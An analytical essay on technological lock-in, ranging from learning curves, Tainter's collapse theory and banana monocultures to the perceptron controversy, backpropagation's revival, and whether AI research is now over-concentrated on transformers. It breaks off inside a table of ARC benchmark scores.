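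Levitt and March cite studies of aircraft production in which the labour needed for each airframe fell as factories built more of them. Suppose the cost of a product similarly falls by 20% every time a company doubles the number it has made with a given method. The first unit costs 100 with the old method and 80 with a new one. A company that has made 1,024 units with the old method now pays about 11 for each, so the new method looks much worse. If the company switched, it would need to make 512 units to get back to that cost, and 1,024 before its costs fell below what they would have been had it kept using the old method. A newcomer with no experience of either method would choose the new one because it is cheaper from the first unit.

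The trap is less likely to last if the new method is much better or if people learn it quickly. If the first unit cost 50 instead of 80, the company above would match its current costs after about 120 units. Levitt and March cite the typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine as examples of the trap, but the evidence that either was inferior is weaker than they suggest.

A competency trap may do little harm in stable conditions. It becomes dangerous when the old method stops working, because the organisation then has to learn a new one while its income is falling.

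Researchers who study resilience, a system's ability to absorb shocks and keep working, describe a related problem called a rigidity trap. In the mathematical model in *Adaptive Capacity and Traps* (Carpenter and Brock, 2008), too much control makes a system less able to adapt and more likely to break down catastrophically. Too little control causes a "poverty trap", in which people cannot gather enough ideas and resources to solve their problems. Loosening control therefore helps some systems and harms others.

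Fire control in the American West is an example of excessive control. In 1935 the US Forest Service told its crews to control every fire by ten o'clock the next morning. Many pine forests had previously burned lightly every few years. Without these fires, dead wood and young trees built up, and later fires were harder to stop. The forest model has a fixed design that meets an unexpected pattern of sparks, whereas in the West the effort to prevent small fires changed the forest itself.

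In 2008 Michelle Hegmon and colleagues compared three ancient societies in the American Southwest and found that the least rigid, the Mimbres, went through the least painful transformation. Three cases are too few to show that rigidity caused the hardship, especially since archaeologists have to infer both from remains.

The Resilience Alliance's *Adaptive capacity* links an ecosystem's ability to adapt with its biological diversity, and a society's with institutions that store knowledge and balance power between groups. A country can therefore preserve options it rarely uses by retaining experts as well as storing seeds.

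### Diminishing returns to complexity

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter offers a broader account in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, soldiers, specialists and infrastructure. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones bring less and still take resources to support. Eventually a society uses so many resources to maintain itself that it has few left for emergencies. It may then collapse, by which Tainter means losing much of its social and political complexity within a few decades.

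For example, suppose that *n* layers of administration bring a society benefits of 20√*n* and cost 5 each. The society's surplus is 20 with four layers, 15 with nine and zero with sixteen. It could therefore cover a loss of 10 from a drought or invasion with nine layers, but not with sixteen. Rulers may still add layers beyond the fourth, because each seems necessary to deal with a particular crisis and officials seldom abolish their own jobs.

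Tainter's best-known case is the Western Roman Empire. Conquest brought in treasure at first, but when expansion slowed, the empire had to pay for its defence out of ordinary taxes. Emperors cut the silver content of their main coin, which was nearly pure under Augustus, to less than 5% by about 270. Later emperors enlarged the army and bureaucracy, and Tainter argues that the resulting taxes drove peasants off the land and left the empire unable to withstand invasion.

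Other historians doubt that complexity brought down the western Roman Empire. Peter Heather points to archaeological surveys that show a prosperous countryside in much of the fourth-century empire, and gives more weight to stronger enemies beyond the frontier. The eastern half had similar taxes and offices, yet outlasted the western half by almost a thousand years, which suggests that complexity alone did not decide the outcome. The east was also richer, and its best provinces were less exposed to attack.

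Jared Diamond thinks several complex societies let their resources run out, and he criticises Tainter for doubting that they would. Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee question the idea of collapse, because people often moved, reorganised and kept much of their culture when a state fell. Tainter can accept this point because he defines collapse as a loss of political complexity, not the disappearance of a people.

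A more serious difficulty is that the benefit of an additional official or legion is hard to measure. If historians infer from a state's fall that the benefits had become too small, the theory cannot be proved wrong. Tainter offers separate evidence, such as taxes and coinage, but it shows rising costs more clearly than falling benefits. His account plausibly explains how a society loses its reserves, but it is not an established law of collapse.

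### How specialisation pays for protection

Specialisation can also increase a society's reserves. In the earlier example, one design yields 110 in an ordinary year and 20 in a bad one, while its rival yields 100 and 80. A user of the first design who saves the extra 10 each ordinary year can, after six years, cover the gap of 60 between the two designs in a bad year. The savings won't be enough if the bad year comes in year two, or if competition has forced the user to cut prices and spend the savings.

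Rich, specialised economies can also afford research. By late summer 1970, while the blight was still spreading, corn pathologists had identified its cause and a possible solution. A country of small farms growing many local varieties would probably have suffered less from race T, but it would have grown less corn in other years and might not have had the laboratories to study the disease.

Trade can spread risk even though it encourages each region to specialise. Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson found that after railways reached districts in colonial India, poor rainfall there was much less likely to cause famine. Francesco Caselli and colleagues estimated in 2020 that trade had made income less volatile in most countries in recent decades. In their model, having buyers and suppliers in several countries usually reduced volatility by more than specialising increased it.

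This is strong evidence against the idea that specialisation always makes a society more fragile. But trade protects a country only while its partners have something to sell and are willing to sell it. In 2008, India, Vietnam and other exporters restricted rice sales as prices rose, so importers lost several suppliers at once. The formula for farms also applies to suppliers, so ten suppliers provide little security if their decisions have a correlation of 0.9.

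### When does a shock become stagnation?

A shock is most likely to cause lasting stagnation when no good alternative has survived and replacement is slow. American corn had neither problem, because seed companies still had plants with normal cytoplasm and farmers bought new hybrid seed every year.

Banana exporters recovered much more slowly. In the early twentieth century they relied on one variety, Gros Michel, which growers reproduce from cuttings, so the plants are genetically almost identical. Panama disease, caused by a soil fungus, spread through plantations in Central America. United Fruit, the largest exporter, kept clearing new land for Gros Michel for decades, because its plantations, ships and customers suited that variety. Its smaller rival Standard Fruit switched to the resistant Cavendish variety first, and United Fruit followed in the 1960s. Cavendish bruised more easily,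 so the companies had to pack it in boxes instead of shipping whole bunches.

Even this loss was long but not permanent, because the Cavendish banana already existed. Without it, breeders would have had to develop a replacement while growers lost the income that might have paid for the work. A shock that also scatters the specialists who could develop a replacement can reduce growth for much longer than the original damage lasts.

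Cavendish bananas now dominate the export trade, and a newer strain of the fungus, which reached Colombia in 2019, can kill them. Australian regulators approved a genetically modified, resistant Cavendish in 2024, and its developers intend to keep it in reserve in case the disease devastates Australia's plantations.

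## Was AI research stuck on the wrong approach before?

AI researchers have already gone back once to an approach that most of them had dropped, neural networks. A neural network is a system of simple connected units that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of its connections. Neural networks attracted money and press attention around 1960, had nearly disappeared from AI by 1970, revived in the mid-1980s and became the leading approach after 2012. In between, most of the field worked on symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules for a computer to reason with. This looks like lock-in, but neural networks may simply have needed faster computers.

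### What Minsky and Papert proved

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, built a neural network called the perceptron with money from the US Office of Naval Research. It had a "retina" of 400 light sensors, 512 intermediate units and eight output units. Each output unit fired if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeded a threshold. Training changed only the weights between the intermediate and output units. Rosenblatt showed that if some set of weights could do a task, the machine would find one after a finite number of corrections.

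For some tasks no such weights exist. The simplest is "exclusive or", where a unit with two inputs must fire when exactly one of them is on. If the weights are *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*, then *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*, because either input alone must make the unit fire. The unit must not fire when both inputs are off, so *t* is at least zero. That makes *a* + *b* greater than *t* too, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on. Adding a "hidden" unit solves the problem. It fires only when both inputs are on, and sends a negative signal that cancels them.

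In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved similar limits for harder tasks, such as telling whether a figure is all in one piece. They let each intermediate unit see only a small part of the retina, because they thought a network was interesting only if it combined simple local judgements. They drew a figure in two pieces, too long for any unit to see both ends. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both leaves the figure in two. Since no unit sees both ends, each change adds the same amount to the perceptron's total whether or not the other end has changed. Either amount alone must be enough to cross the threshold, so the two together cross it as well, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the last figure as one piece.

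Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks with several layers of adjustable weights. They offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and said confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem.

People who built neural networks already knew about these limits. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, notes that Rosenblatt had listed the connectedness problem among his machine's worst failings in 1962. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied to *Perceptrons* that people are bad at such tasks too, since nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots.

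Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Papert later distanced himself from that reading. In his 1988 essay *One AI or Many?* (Daily Papert), he describes the standard history as a romantic story with echoes of a fairy tale, though he admits he is not a neutral observer.

### People and money had already moved

The book came out too late to have caused the retreat by itself. Two of the three main American groups had turned to other work by about 1966, which was sensible because nobody could solve the problem of training more than one layer of weights. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had repeatedly failed to do it, but its learning rule for a single layer worked very well in antennas, and engineers at Bell Laboratories applied the same ideas to telephone lines. The group at the Stanford Research Institute could not train a second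 layer either. It hired one of Minsky's students to teach it Lisp, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and built a mobile robot called Shakey.

Rosenblatt continued, but with little money. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that its grants were around $40,000 to $50,000, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA backed symbolic AI and provided about three-quarters of American AI funding between 1964 and 1974. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had already failed, well before 1969, to attract larger sums. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

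Some of this resembles increasing returns. Symbolic researchers at ARPA-funded centres had the best access to digital computers, which were improving quickly, while the early neural machines were partly analogue. Each group that left neural-network research also left fewer colleagues for those who remained. Kortum suspects a similar loss of critical mass in research on electric cars.

In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) re-examines the proofs and how people used them. He argues that symbolic AI's growing authority produced the official view that neural networks had to be abandoned. His interviews support the claim that readers concluded more from the proofs than the proofs showed. They are less useful for judging whether abandoning neural networks was a mistake. In his thesis, he assumes from the start that one side's technical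 superiority cannot explain why a controversy ends, so he does not test whether symbolic AI was the more promising approach at the time.

Paul Werbos's experience is more direct evidence that the consensus blocked a good idea. As a doctoral student at Harvard, he worked out a way to train neural networks with several layers. He recalls that he took it to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 and that Minsky told him it was not promising. Werbos included the method in his 1974 thesis but applied it to forecasting. The account of the meeting relies on his memory, but the method was a version of the one that revived the field in 1986.

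### The return of neural networks

That method is backpropagation. The program compares the network's output for an example with the right answer. It then works backwards from the error, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight contributed, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. This requires units whose output rises smoothly, because the all-or-nothing units of the 1960s have no useful slope.

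*Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes two methods from the 1980s that could train neural networks with several layers. The first, the Boltzmann machine, was closer to biology because each change to the network depended only on nearby units. The second, backpropagation, was far more efficient, so researchers adopted it instead. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the influential version of backpropagation in 1986.

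A program called NETtalk soon used it to learn to read English aloud. After about twelve hours of training on 1,024 words, it was 95% accurate on those words and 78% accurate on new text from the same speaker. Digital Equipment's commercial program DECtalk, which used hand-written rules, still performed better. But NETtalk had taken a summer to develop, while DECtalk drew on about fifteen years of research. (Its creator replied that the comparable part had taken three.)

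Researchers moved quickly once they had a method that worked. By one count, the neural-network community grew from 200 people in 1986 to 1,200 in 1988. ARPA, by then called DARPA, considered a $390 million programme and approved $33 million. A researcher could test the method on an existing computer for very little money. If lock-in had kept people away, it was far weaker than in railways or reactors.

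### Expert systems and Lisp machines

Symbolic AI was at its commercial peak when neural networks returned. Its main product was the expert system, a program containing rules that specialists had explained to programmers. A medical system might have a rule that a patient with certain symptoms and a certain test result probably has a particular infection. Digital Equipment used a system called XCON to choose the parts for each computer order, and by common estimates it saved the company up to $40 million a year.

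Expert systems failed badly outside the area their rules covered. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat described telling a program for skin diseases about a rusty car, which it diagnosed with measles. Its rules did not include the fact that cars don't catch diseases. Programmers could add that fact, but they could not foresee every such gap.

Adding rules also made the systems expensive to maintain, because a new rule can interfere with any of the old ones. A system with 750 rules, about the size of the first XCON, has roughly 280,000 pairs of rules that might conflict, and one with 10,000 rules, as XCON had by the late 1980s, has about 50 million. Most pairs never interact, but people have to find the ones that do. Digital's products also kept changing, so its staff had to revise a large share of the rules every year.

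Many developers wrote expert systems on Lisp machines, computers with hardware designed to run Lisp quickly. Symbolics, the leading maker, charged around $100,000 for one. The market collapsed around 1987, when ordinary workstations that cost much less could run Lisp well enough. Makers of general-purpose chips had far more customers than Symbolics, so they could spend more on developing each new generation.

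Lisp machines therefore did not lock in symbolic AI's users, who could move their programs to cheaper computers without waiting for anyone else and did so within a few years. The Lisp language lasted longer, but the episode is evidence that specialised hardware does not always lock a field in.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The Japanese government made a larger bet on symbolic AI. In 1982 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason with stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. Early reports put the budget at $850 million, but by 1992 the project had spent a little over ¥50 billion, about $400 million.

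The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer gives the computer facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, if a program is given the facts that Aiko is Ben's mother and Ben is Chie's father, and a rule defining a grandmother, it can deduce that Aiko is Chie's grandmother. The project's engineers planned special machines that would make many such deductions at once.

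They built computers with hundreds of processors and the software to run them. But coordinating the processors was difficult, and their new language gave up the automatic search for alternative answers that had made logic programming attractive. Few companies wanted the machines, because ordinary processors had improved so much. The hardest goals, such as understanding speech and everyday language, needed more than faster deduction.

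Other governments started similar programmes before they knew whether Japan's would succeed. Britain started the Alvey programme, and the United States started its Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent $1 billion over ten years on AI and computer hardware. Fear of falling behind Japan thus brought new money to symbolic AI in several countries. But the money did not keep the field focused on symbolic AI for long. Neural networks revived while all three programmes were still running, and Japan's next large computing project included them.

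The Fifth Generation project was an expensive wrong guess, but its planners chose logic programming deliberately in 1982, not because of an earlier accident. The project was also too small to explain much of Japan's wider slowdown.

### The hardware lottery

Lisp machines and the Fifth Generation computers were attempts to build hardware for a favoured idea. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) examines the reverse, how the available hardware and software decide which ideas succeed. Hooker calls it a hardware lottery when an idea wins because it suits existing machines and not because it is better than its rivals. The losing ideas can then look like failures for decades.

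One of her examples is Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, an 1837 design for a mechanical programmable computer. Nobody could make its parts precisely and cheaply enough, and engineers rediscovered the principle a century later with electronics. Her main modern example is neural networks, which need huge numbers of simple multiplications that can run at the same time, while ordinary processors mostly handle instructions in sequence. Lisp and the logic language Prolog also suited symbolic work better than neural networks.

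Graphics processors, which companies developed for video games, happen to be good at the arithmetic that neural networks require. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats in video images. A year later Adam Coates and colleagues trained a network of similar size on three computers with graphics processors. The best-known success, also in 2012, was AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained on two graphics cards in under a week. It misidentified about 15% of images in a major competition, compared with 26% for the next best entry. Neural networks thus benefited from hardware developed for video games, much as electric cars benefited from batteries developed for cameras and laptops.

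*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out, using AlexNet as its example, that suitable hardware can speed up progress by concentrating effort on ideas that work now. But such hardware can also delay ideas that do not fit it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) notes that researchers can also influence hardware by writing software for machines that do not exist yet, which creates a market for them. The Fifth Generation project shows that this can fail even with government funding.

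Hardware does not explain every neglected idea. Fishman and Hancox-Li say that spiking networks, whose units respond to brief pulses as brain cells do, have attracted little interest largely because standard hardware runs them poorly. But they also describe how each brain cell transforms signals before adding them up. Programmers could often imitate this by changing one line of code, but few have. Unsuitable hardware cannot explain that neglect, so anyone claiming a hardware lottery has to show that the idea would do well on better hardware.

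### Did the neglect cost much?

Papert said that the demonstrations of the 1980s could have been done in 1970 "with ease". He meant it as a criticism, because he thought the problems were too small to prove anything. But if he was right, slow computers don't explain why backpropagation was delayed.

Commenters in a LessWrong discussion, *The Perceptron Controversy*, disagree about whether neural networks would have been affordable earlier. A computer engineer argues that they would not, since the machine has to look up every weight to produce each output, while a short program can reuse a small, cheap processor. Another commenter replies that the successes of the following decades needed only about 20,000 weights, and estimates that TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from 1992, took 2 × 10¹³ calculations to train. This commenter's claim that $10,000 of hardware could have done this in a day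 in 1970 is far too optimistic, because the fastest computer then on sale, Control Data's 7600, cost about $5 million and managed roughly ten million calculations a second.

At that speed, training three well-known networks would have taken very different amounts of time. The figures for NETtalk and AlexNet are rough estimates based on each network's size and training.

| Network | Calculations needed | Time on a Control Data 7600 |
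|---|---|---|
| NETtalk (1980s) | 3 × 10¹⁰ | About an hour |
| TD-Gammon (1992) | 2 × 10¹³ | About three weeks |
| AlexNet (2012) | 5 × 10¹⁷ | About 1,600 years |

Researchers in 1970 could therefore have trained NETtalk and, at great expense, TD-Gammon, which needed no dataset because it learned by playing against itself. They could not have trained AlexNet. Its 1.2 million labelled photographs would also have filled more than 2,000 of the largest disk packs of the time, and there was no internet to collect them from.

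The history after 1986 also suggests that neglect was not the main obstacle. Neural networks then had a training method, money and hundreds of new researchers. The networks had some practical uses, such as reading handwritten cheques, but many researchers turned to other methods in the 1990s, and the decisive success did not come until 2012. By 1971, Alexey Ivakhnenko in Kiev had already trained networks with as many as eight layers using a different method, and this did not transform AI either.

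An earlier start might still have produced better methods. Suppose two more decades of work had made training 100 times more efficient. In 1987 the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski estimated that the cost of computing had been falling tenfold every five years. At that rate, a hundredfold improvement would bring a result such as AlexNet forward by ten years, provided the data existed, and a tenfold improvement would bring it forward by five. Twenty years of neglect could therefore have delayed such a result by less than twenty years.

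A fairer test would give neural networks and the symbolic programs of 1975 the same tasks, using only the computing power, memory and data available then. If the networks did better at similar cost, the field probably missed something useful. Researchers could also trace how much of the networks' later improvement came from ideas that needed no new hardware. If most of it did, more researchers might have found those ideas sooner. If it came mainly from more computing power and data, neglecting neural networks did little harm. The test would be imperfect because today's researchers already know which techniques work.

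On present evidence, the events of the 1960s and the rebuff Werbos received probably delayed backpropagation by around a decade, but the evidence that they greatly delayed today's AI is weak. Symbolic AI also produced useful programs during those years, so moving all its funding to neural networks in 1970 might well have been worse.

A small number of researchers was enough to revive work on neural networks. During the 1970s Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and a few others kept studying them, often in psychology or neuroscience departments, where they did not have to compete with symbolic AI for approval. Hinton and James Anderson brought several of the scattered groups together at a meeting in California in 1979. After interest fell again, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began a programme in 2004 that supported Hinton,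 Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others. The programme cost very little compared with the Fifth Generation project.

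## Is AI research locked in to one approach now?

Neural networks have come to dominate AI so thoroughly since their revival that some researchers worry they are crowding out other approaches. The leading systems also share one kind of neural network, the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) names it as the basis of OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, Anthropic's Claude and Google's own Gemini. A transformer splits text into pieces called tokens and compares them with one another to predict what comes next. Developers have improved it largely by training bigger versions on more data.

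A field can be narrow without being locked in, because researchers may all prefer the best method available and still be free to switch. A locked-in field can also improve quickly. Narrowness, lock-in and stagnation are therefore separate claims about AI research, and the evidence for each is different.

### How varied is AI research?

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) picked out roughly 100,000 AI papers from 1.84 million posted on the preprint site arXiv up to August 2020. They used software to sort the vocabulary of the abstracts into several hundred topics.

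They then applied three measures of diversity. Balance depends on how evenly papers are spread over the topics. A measure by Weitzman, the economist who modelled crop varieties, depends on how different the topics are, regardless of how many papers each has. The Rao-Stirling index combines the two. For every pair of topics, it multiplies together their two shares of the papers and the distance between them, then adds up the results. The table applies the measures to three invented fields with two topics each. In the table, balance is one minus the sum of the squared shares, and the index counts each pair in both orders.

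| Field | Balance | Weitzman | Rao-Stirling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, distance 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Equal shares, distance 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Shares of 90% and 10%, distance 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.14 |

Two measures of diversity, balance and the Rao-Stirling index, rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. A third, Weitzman's measure, rose earlier and also flattened. The results were similar when Klinger and colleagues changed the topic software, the definition of AI or the number of papers from each year, though in some versions diversity fell slightly. Diversity stopped growing even though 60% of the AI papers appeared after 2018.

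Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 papers from each group and found the company papers less diverse on every measure. Their regressions are weaker evidence. They ran 18 versions to test whether companies were narrower than other organisations that published equally often, and starred the company result as statistically significant in all 18. But 11 of these results have t-values (the estimate divided by its standard error) below about 1.65, the minimum for a single star, and only five pass the usual threshold of 1.96. The narrowest organisations included four universities (MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon) as well as Google and Microsoft, though the margins of error were wide.

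Later studies agree that AI research became more concentrated but disagree about when. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted 494,311 papers from AI journals and conferences into 150 topics. Papers spread more evenly across the topics until about 2012, then became more concentrated through 2021, when the data end. That shift began just when Klinger and colleagues find diversity rising. One possible reason is that some of the rise reflects new groups starting to post to the preprint collection, where 94% of the AI papers date from after 2012.

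Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, studied 7.2 million computer-science papers. They measured how unequally the field's attention was spread across keywords, on a scale where zero means perfect equality. The figure stayed flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025. But AI's share of computer science grew from 40% to over 55% in the same years, so the rise may mostly reflect other fields shrinking relative to AI. Within AI, Lu and colleagues found more new ideas and fewer abandoned ones than elsewhere. They also argue that each breakthrough exhausts its ideas faster than the last, but they count every noun in an abstract as an idea. They acknowledge that the period since 2022 is too short for a firm conclusion.

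At five leading AI conferences, the number of papers with "language model" among their keywords rose from 944 in 2023 to 3,720 in 2025, or 19% of all papers that year (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026, *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*). *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) reports that some older topics, including classical statistical inference, are shrinking in absolute terms. Research communities are also merging. Language researchers published about 4% of their papers at general machine-learning conferences in 2015 and 31% in 2025, according to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026).

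All of these studies count topics rather than designs. By their measures, a conference with papers on medicine, robots and translation would be diverse even if every paper used transformers. A thousand papers on language models would count as narrow, however differently the models were built. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) finds that between 2020 and 2025 attention moved from the size of models to safety, agents and combinations of text with images, but topics can shift like this without any change in the underlying design.

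Concentration may also be efficient. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay on Klinger and colleagues' results, acknowledges that a field that concentrates on one design might simply be wasting less effort on dead ends.

### Do the conditions for lock-in hold?

David's first condition, technical interrelatedness, is easy to find in AI. A transformer mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, which suits graphics processors. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a design that trains efficiently on the available chips attracts more tools, tests and investment, but adds that this does not prove the alternatives were better. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) also includes training data, programming tools and engineers' skills in this feedback.

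But most alternatives are also neural networks that run on the same chips. Albert Gu and Tri Dao designed Mamba, a well-known alternative from 2023, to run efficiently on graphics processors, and redesigned it the next year to make more use of matrix multiplication. Only more unusual designs, such as spiking networks, need new hardware.

Increasing returns are strong for developers. Fishman and Hancox-Li point out that anyone who tries a different approach has less software to build on, less experience to draw on and fewer colleagues. Comparisons between methods are also unfair, because researchers tune the favoured method more carefully. An older kind of image-recognition network performed about as well as transformers on large sets of images after engineers added some of the refinements developed for transformers.

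A neglected design can fall far behind in a few years. Suppose, with invented figures, that two designs start out equally efficient, and engineers make one three times as efficient every year while nobody works on the other. After four years, the neglected design needs 81 times as much computing power for the same result. If some of the improvements also work in the neglected design, making it about 1.7 times as efficient each year, it needs only nine times as much. The older image networks suggest that much of the improvement does carry over.

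Users have much less reason to stay with one design. People can use a chatbot without knowing what kind of neural network it runs on, and its owner could change the network without changing the website. Transformers therefore benefit little from the network effects that kept typists and offices on the same keyboard, though they do benefit from what people learn by using them, as aircraft did in Arthur's example.

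The cost of a full-scale trial is a bigger obstacle. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, cite an estimate that the cost of training leading models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and will pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, testing a rival approach at the leaders' scale would cost about 80 times as much after five years. The data centres are less of an obstacle, since a rival neural network could use the same buildings and often the same chips.

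AI companies can run cheap, small trials and extrapolate from the results, so they have more foresight than the buyers in Arthur's model. But small trials can mislead. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design for language, and found that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing power. A future rival whose advantage also grew with computing power would look unremarkable in a small trial, like the technology in Arthur's example that starts badly and improves quickly.

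Experts have also been poor at predicting what will succeed. Google had a working conversational system in 2021, according to *Pathways to AGI*, but OpenAI was first to turn the transformer into a mass-market chatbot. Khanbayov and Kurban devised a rule to spot research topics that were about to take off. Only 27% of the topics it flagged did, though that was twice the rate for topics picked at random.

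The last condition concerns sponsors. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect a rich company to back a better design and profit from it, and AI has many rich companies. But a company may capture only part of the gain, because researchers change jobs and competitors can copy published ideas. This discourages companies from investing first, as in Acemoglu's model of research, but it also means that the rest of the field could quickly adopt a design that worked.

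AI researchers therefore face high switching costs, but they are not locked in as railways were, because a company that found a better design could gain by being the only one to use it. However, companies have no cheap way to find out whether a design is better at full scale.

### The argument against unification

Fishman and Hancox-Li object to AI's convergence on one design, even if researchers could still switch to another. They accept that convergence has benefits, such as letting a researcher who works on images borrow methods from a paper about language. But every decision to use the familiar method makes it easier to use again, so the alternatives never get a fair trial. They think the only way to find out whether another approach would do better is to put a similar amount of time and energy into it.

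They also value alternatives as a check on results. Suppose two methods each give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is wrong only about 1.2% of the time. If they always make the same errors, that answer is still wrong 10% of the time, so comparing them doesn't help. A second method can therefore be worth having even if it is somewhat less accurate than the first.

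Another argument for keeping several methods draws on research showing that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group whose members are individually better. Its proponents note that this holds only under certain conditions, and that experts can beat a varied group of non-experts. The alternatives must also work well enough to be useful. The case for keeping several methods is convincing, but it doesn't show how much effort the field should move to the alternatives, or that transformers were the wrong choice.

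### Where the alternatives stand in 2026

If a transformer compares every token with every other, 1,000 tokens require about a million comparisons and 100,000 tokens require ten billion. State-space models such as Mamba instead keep a fixed-size summary and update it with each token, so the computation grows only in proportion to the text's length. But the summary can lose details, which makes these models worse at copying or looking up exact passages.

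Several companies combine the two. IBM's Granite 4.0 models, from October 2025, include versions with nine Mamba layers for every transformer layer. Nvidia uses a similar mixture in its Nemotron 3 models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from February 2026, has three layers of a related type that needs less computation for each layer that makes the full comparisons. These hybrids are already commercial products, and companies adopted them without the whole field having to switch at once.

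The Chinese company MiniMax, by contrast, released a large hybrid in January 2025 but returned to full comparisons in its M2 model that October. Its engineers explained that the method that uses less computation had looked as good on standard tests but turned out worse at complex reasoning in larger models. They also said that the software for it was less mature. The first reason suggests that transformers won on merit, and the second suggests that their head start helped them.

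Diffusion language models start with blanks and fill in many tokens at once over several passes, instead of producing one token after another. Google showed an experimental version in May 2025 that was very fast but weaker than its ordinary small model on some reasoning tests. The start-up Inception sells a diffusion model called Mercury. Most of these models still use a transformer to fill in the blanks, so they are more an alternative to producing tokens one at a time than to the transformer itself.

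Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants a larger change. He favours world models, which learn to predict how a situation will develop and use those predictions to plan. They predict a compact description and ignore unimportant details, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. In 2025 his colleagues at Meta trained one on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it in unfamiliar laboratories picked up and placed new objects in 65–80% of attempts. This is promising but far from a general replacement for language models, and the system also uses transformers.

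*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, objects to the current approach on the grounds that "Homogeneity kills research." It argues that shared tools and tests create momentum behind models that write one token at a time, and that errors in such models build up. If every token has an independent 0.1% chance of ruining an answer, an answer with 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, but one with 10,000 tokens has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance. The calculation fails if a model can notice and correct its mistakes. Models that write long chains of reasoning often do this, and they usually answer hard questions better than models that reply at once.

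Two other prominent researchers also want more variety. Llion Jones, who helped invent the transformer, said in October 2025 that he was "absolutely sick" of it. He compared today's work to the years before 2017, when researchers kept refining an older design that the transformer soon made obsolete. In his account, the Google group behind the transformer was free to follow its own ideas, which commercial pressure now makes harder. Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, said a month later that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was returning to an age of research. He thought scaling had drawn so many companies into the same work that companies now outnumbered ideas.

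All three men lead companies that depend on finding something new, so they have a financial interest in this view. But investors have been willing to fund alternatives. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by 2025, although it has not said what method it is pursuing. Jones's Sakana AI raised about $135 million in 2025. The chipmaker AMD led a $250 million investment in 2024 in Liquid AI, which also develops alternative designs. These sums can pay for serious research but not for many trials at the scale of the largest language models.

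A slowdown in AI progress could bring more money to alternative approaches. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) predicts that limits to scaling will force changes in design, much as pesticide-resistant insects forced cotton growers to change how they controlled pests.

### Has progress stalled?

Frey argued in September 2025 that AI needs more exploration because size alone produces few breakthroughs. He cited results on ARC, a set of puzzles that people find fairly easy. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to him, language models grew 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 but still scored only about 5%, while a leaner method called program search had passed 20%.

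ARC has three versions, and Frey's figures fit the first. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) reports that program search won the first competition in 2020 with 19%. In program search, a computer tries many short programs until one reproduces the examples. Refined forms of this method later reached 36%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. But in December of that year, nine months before Frey's article appeared, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the same version of ARC.

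Scores have since risen quickly on all three:

| Version | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
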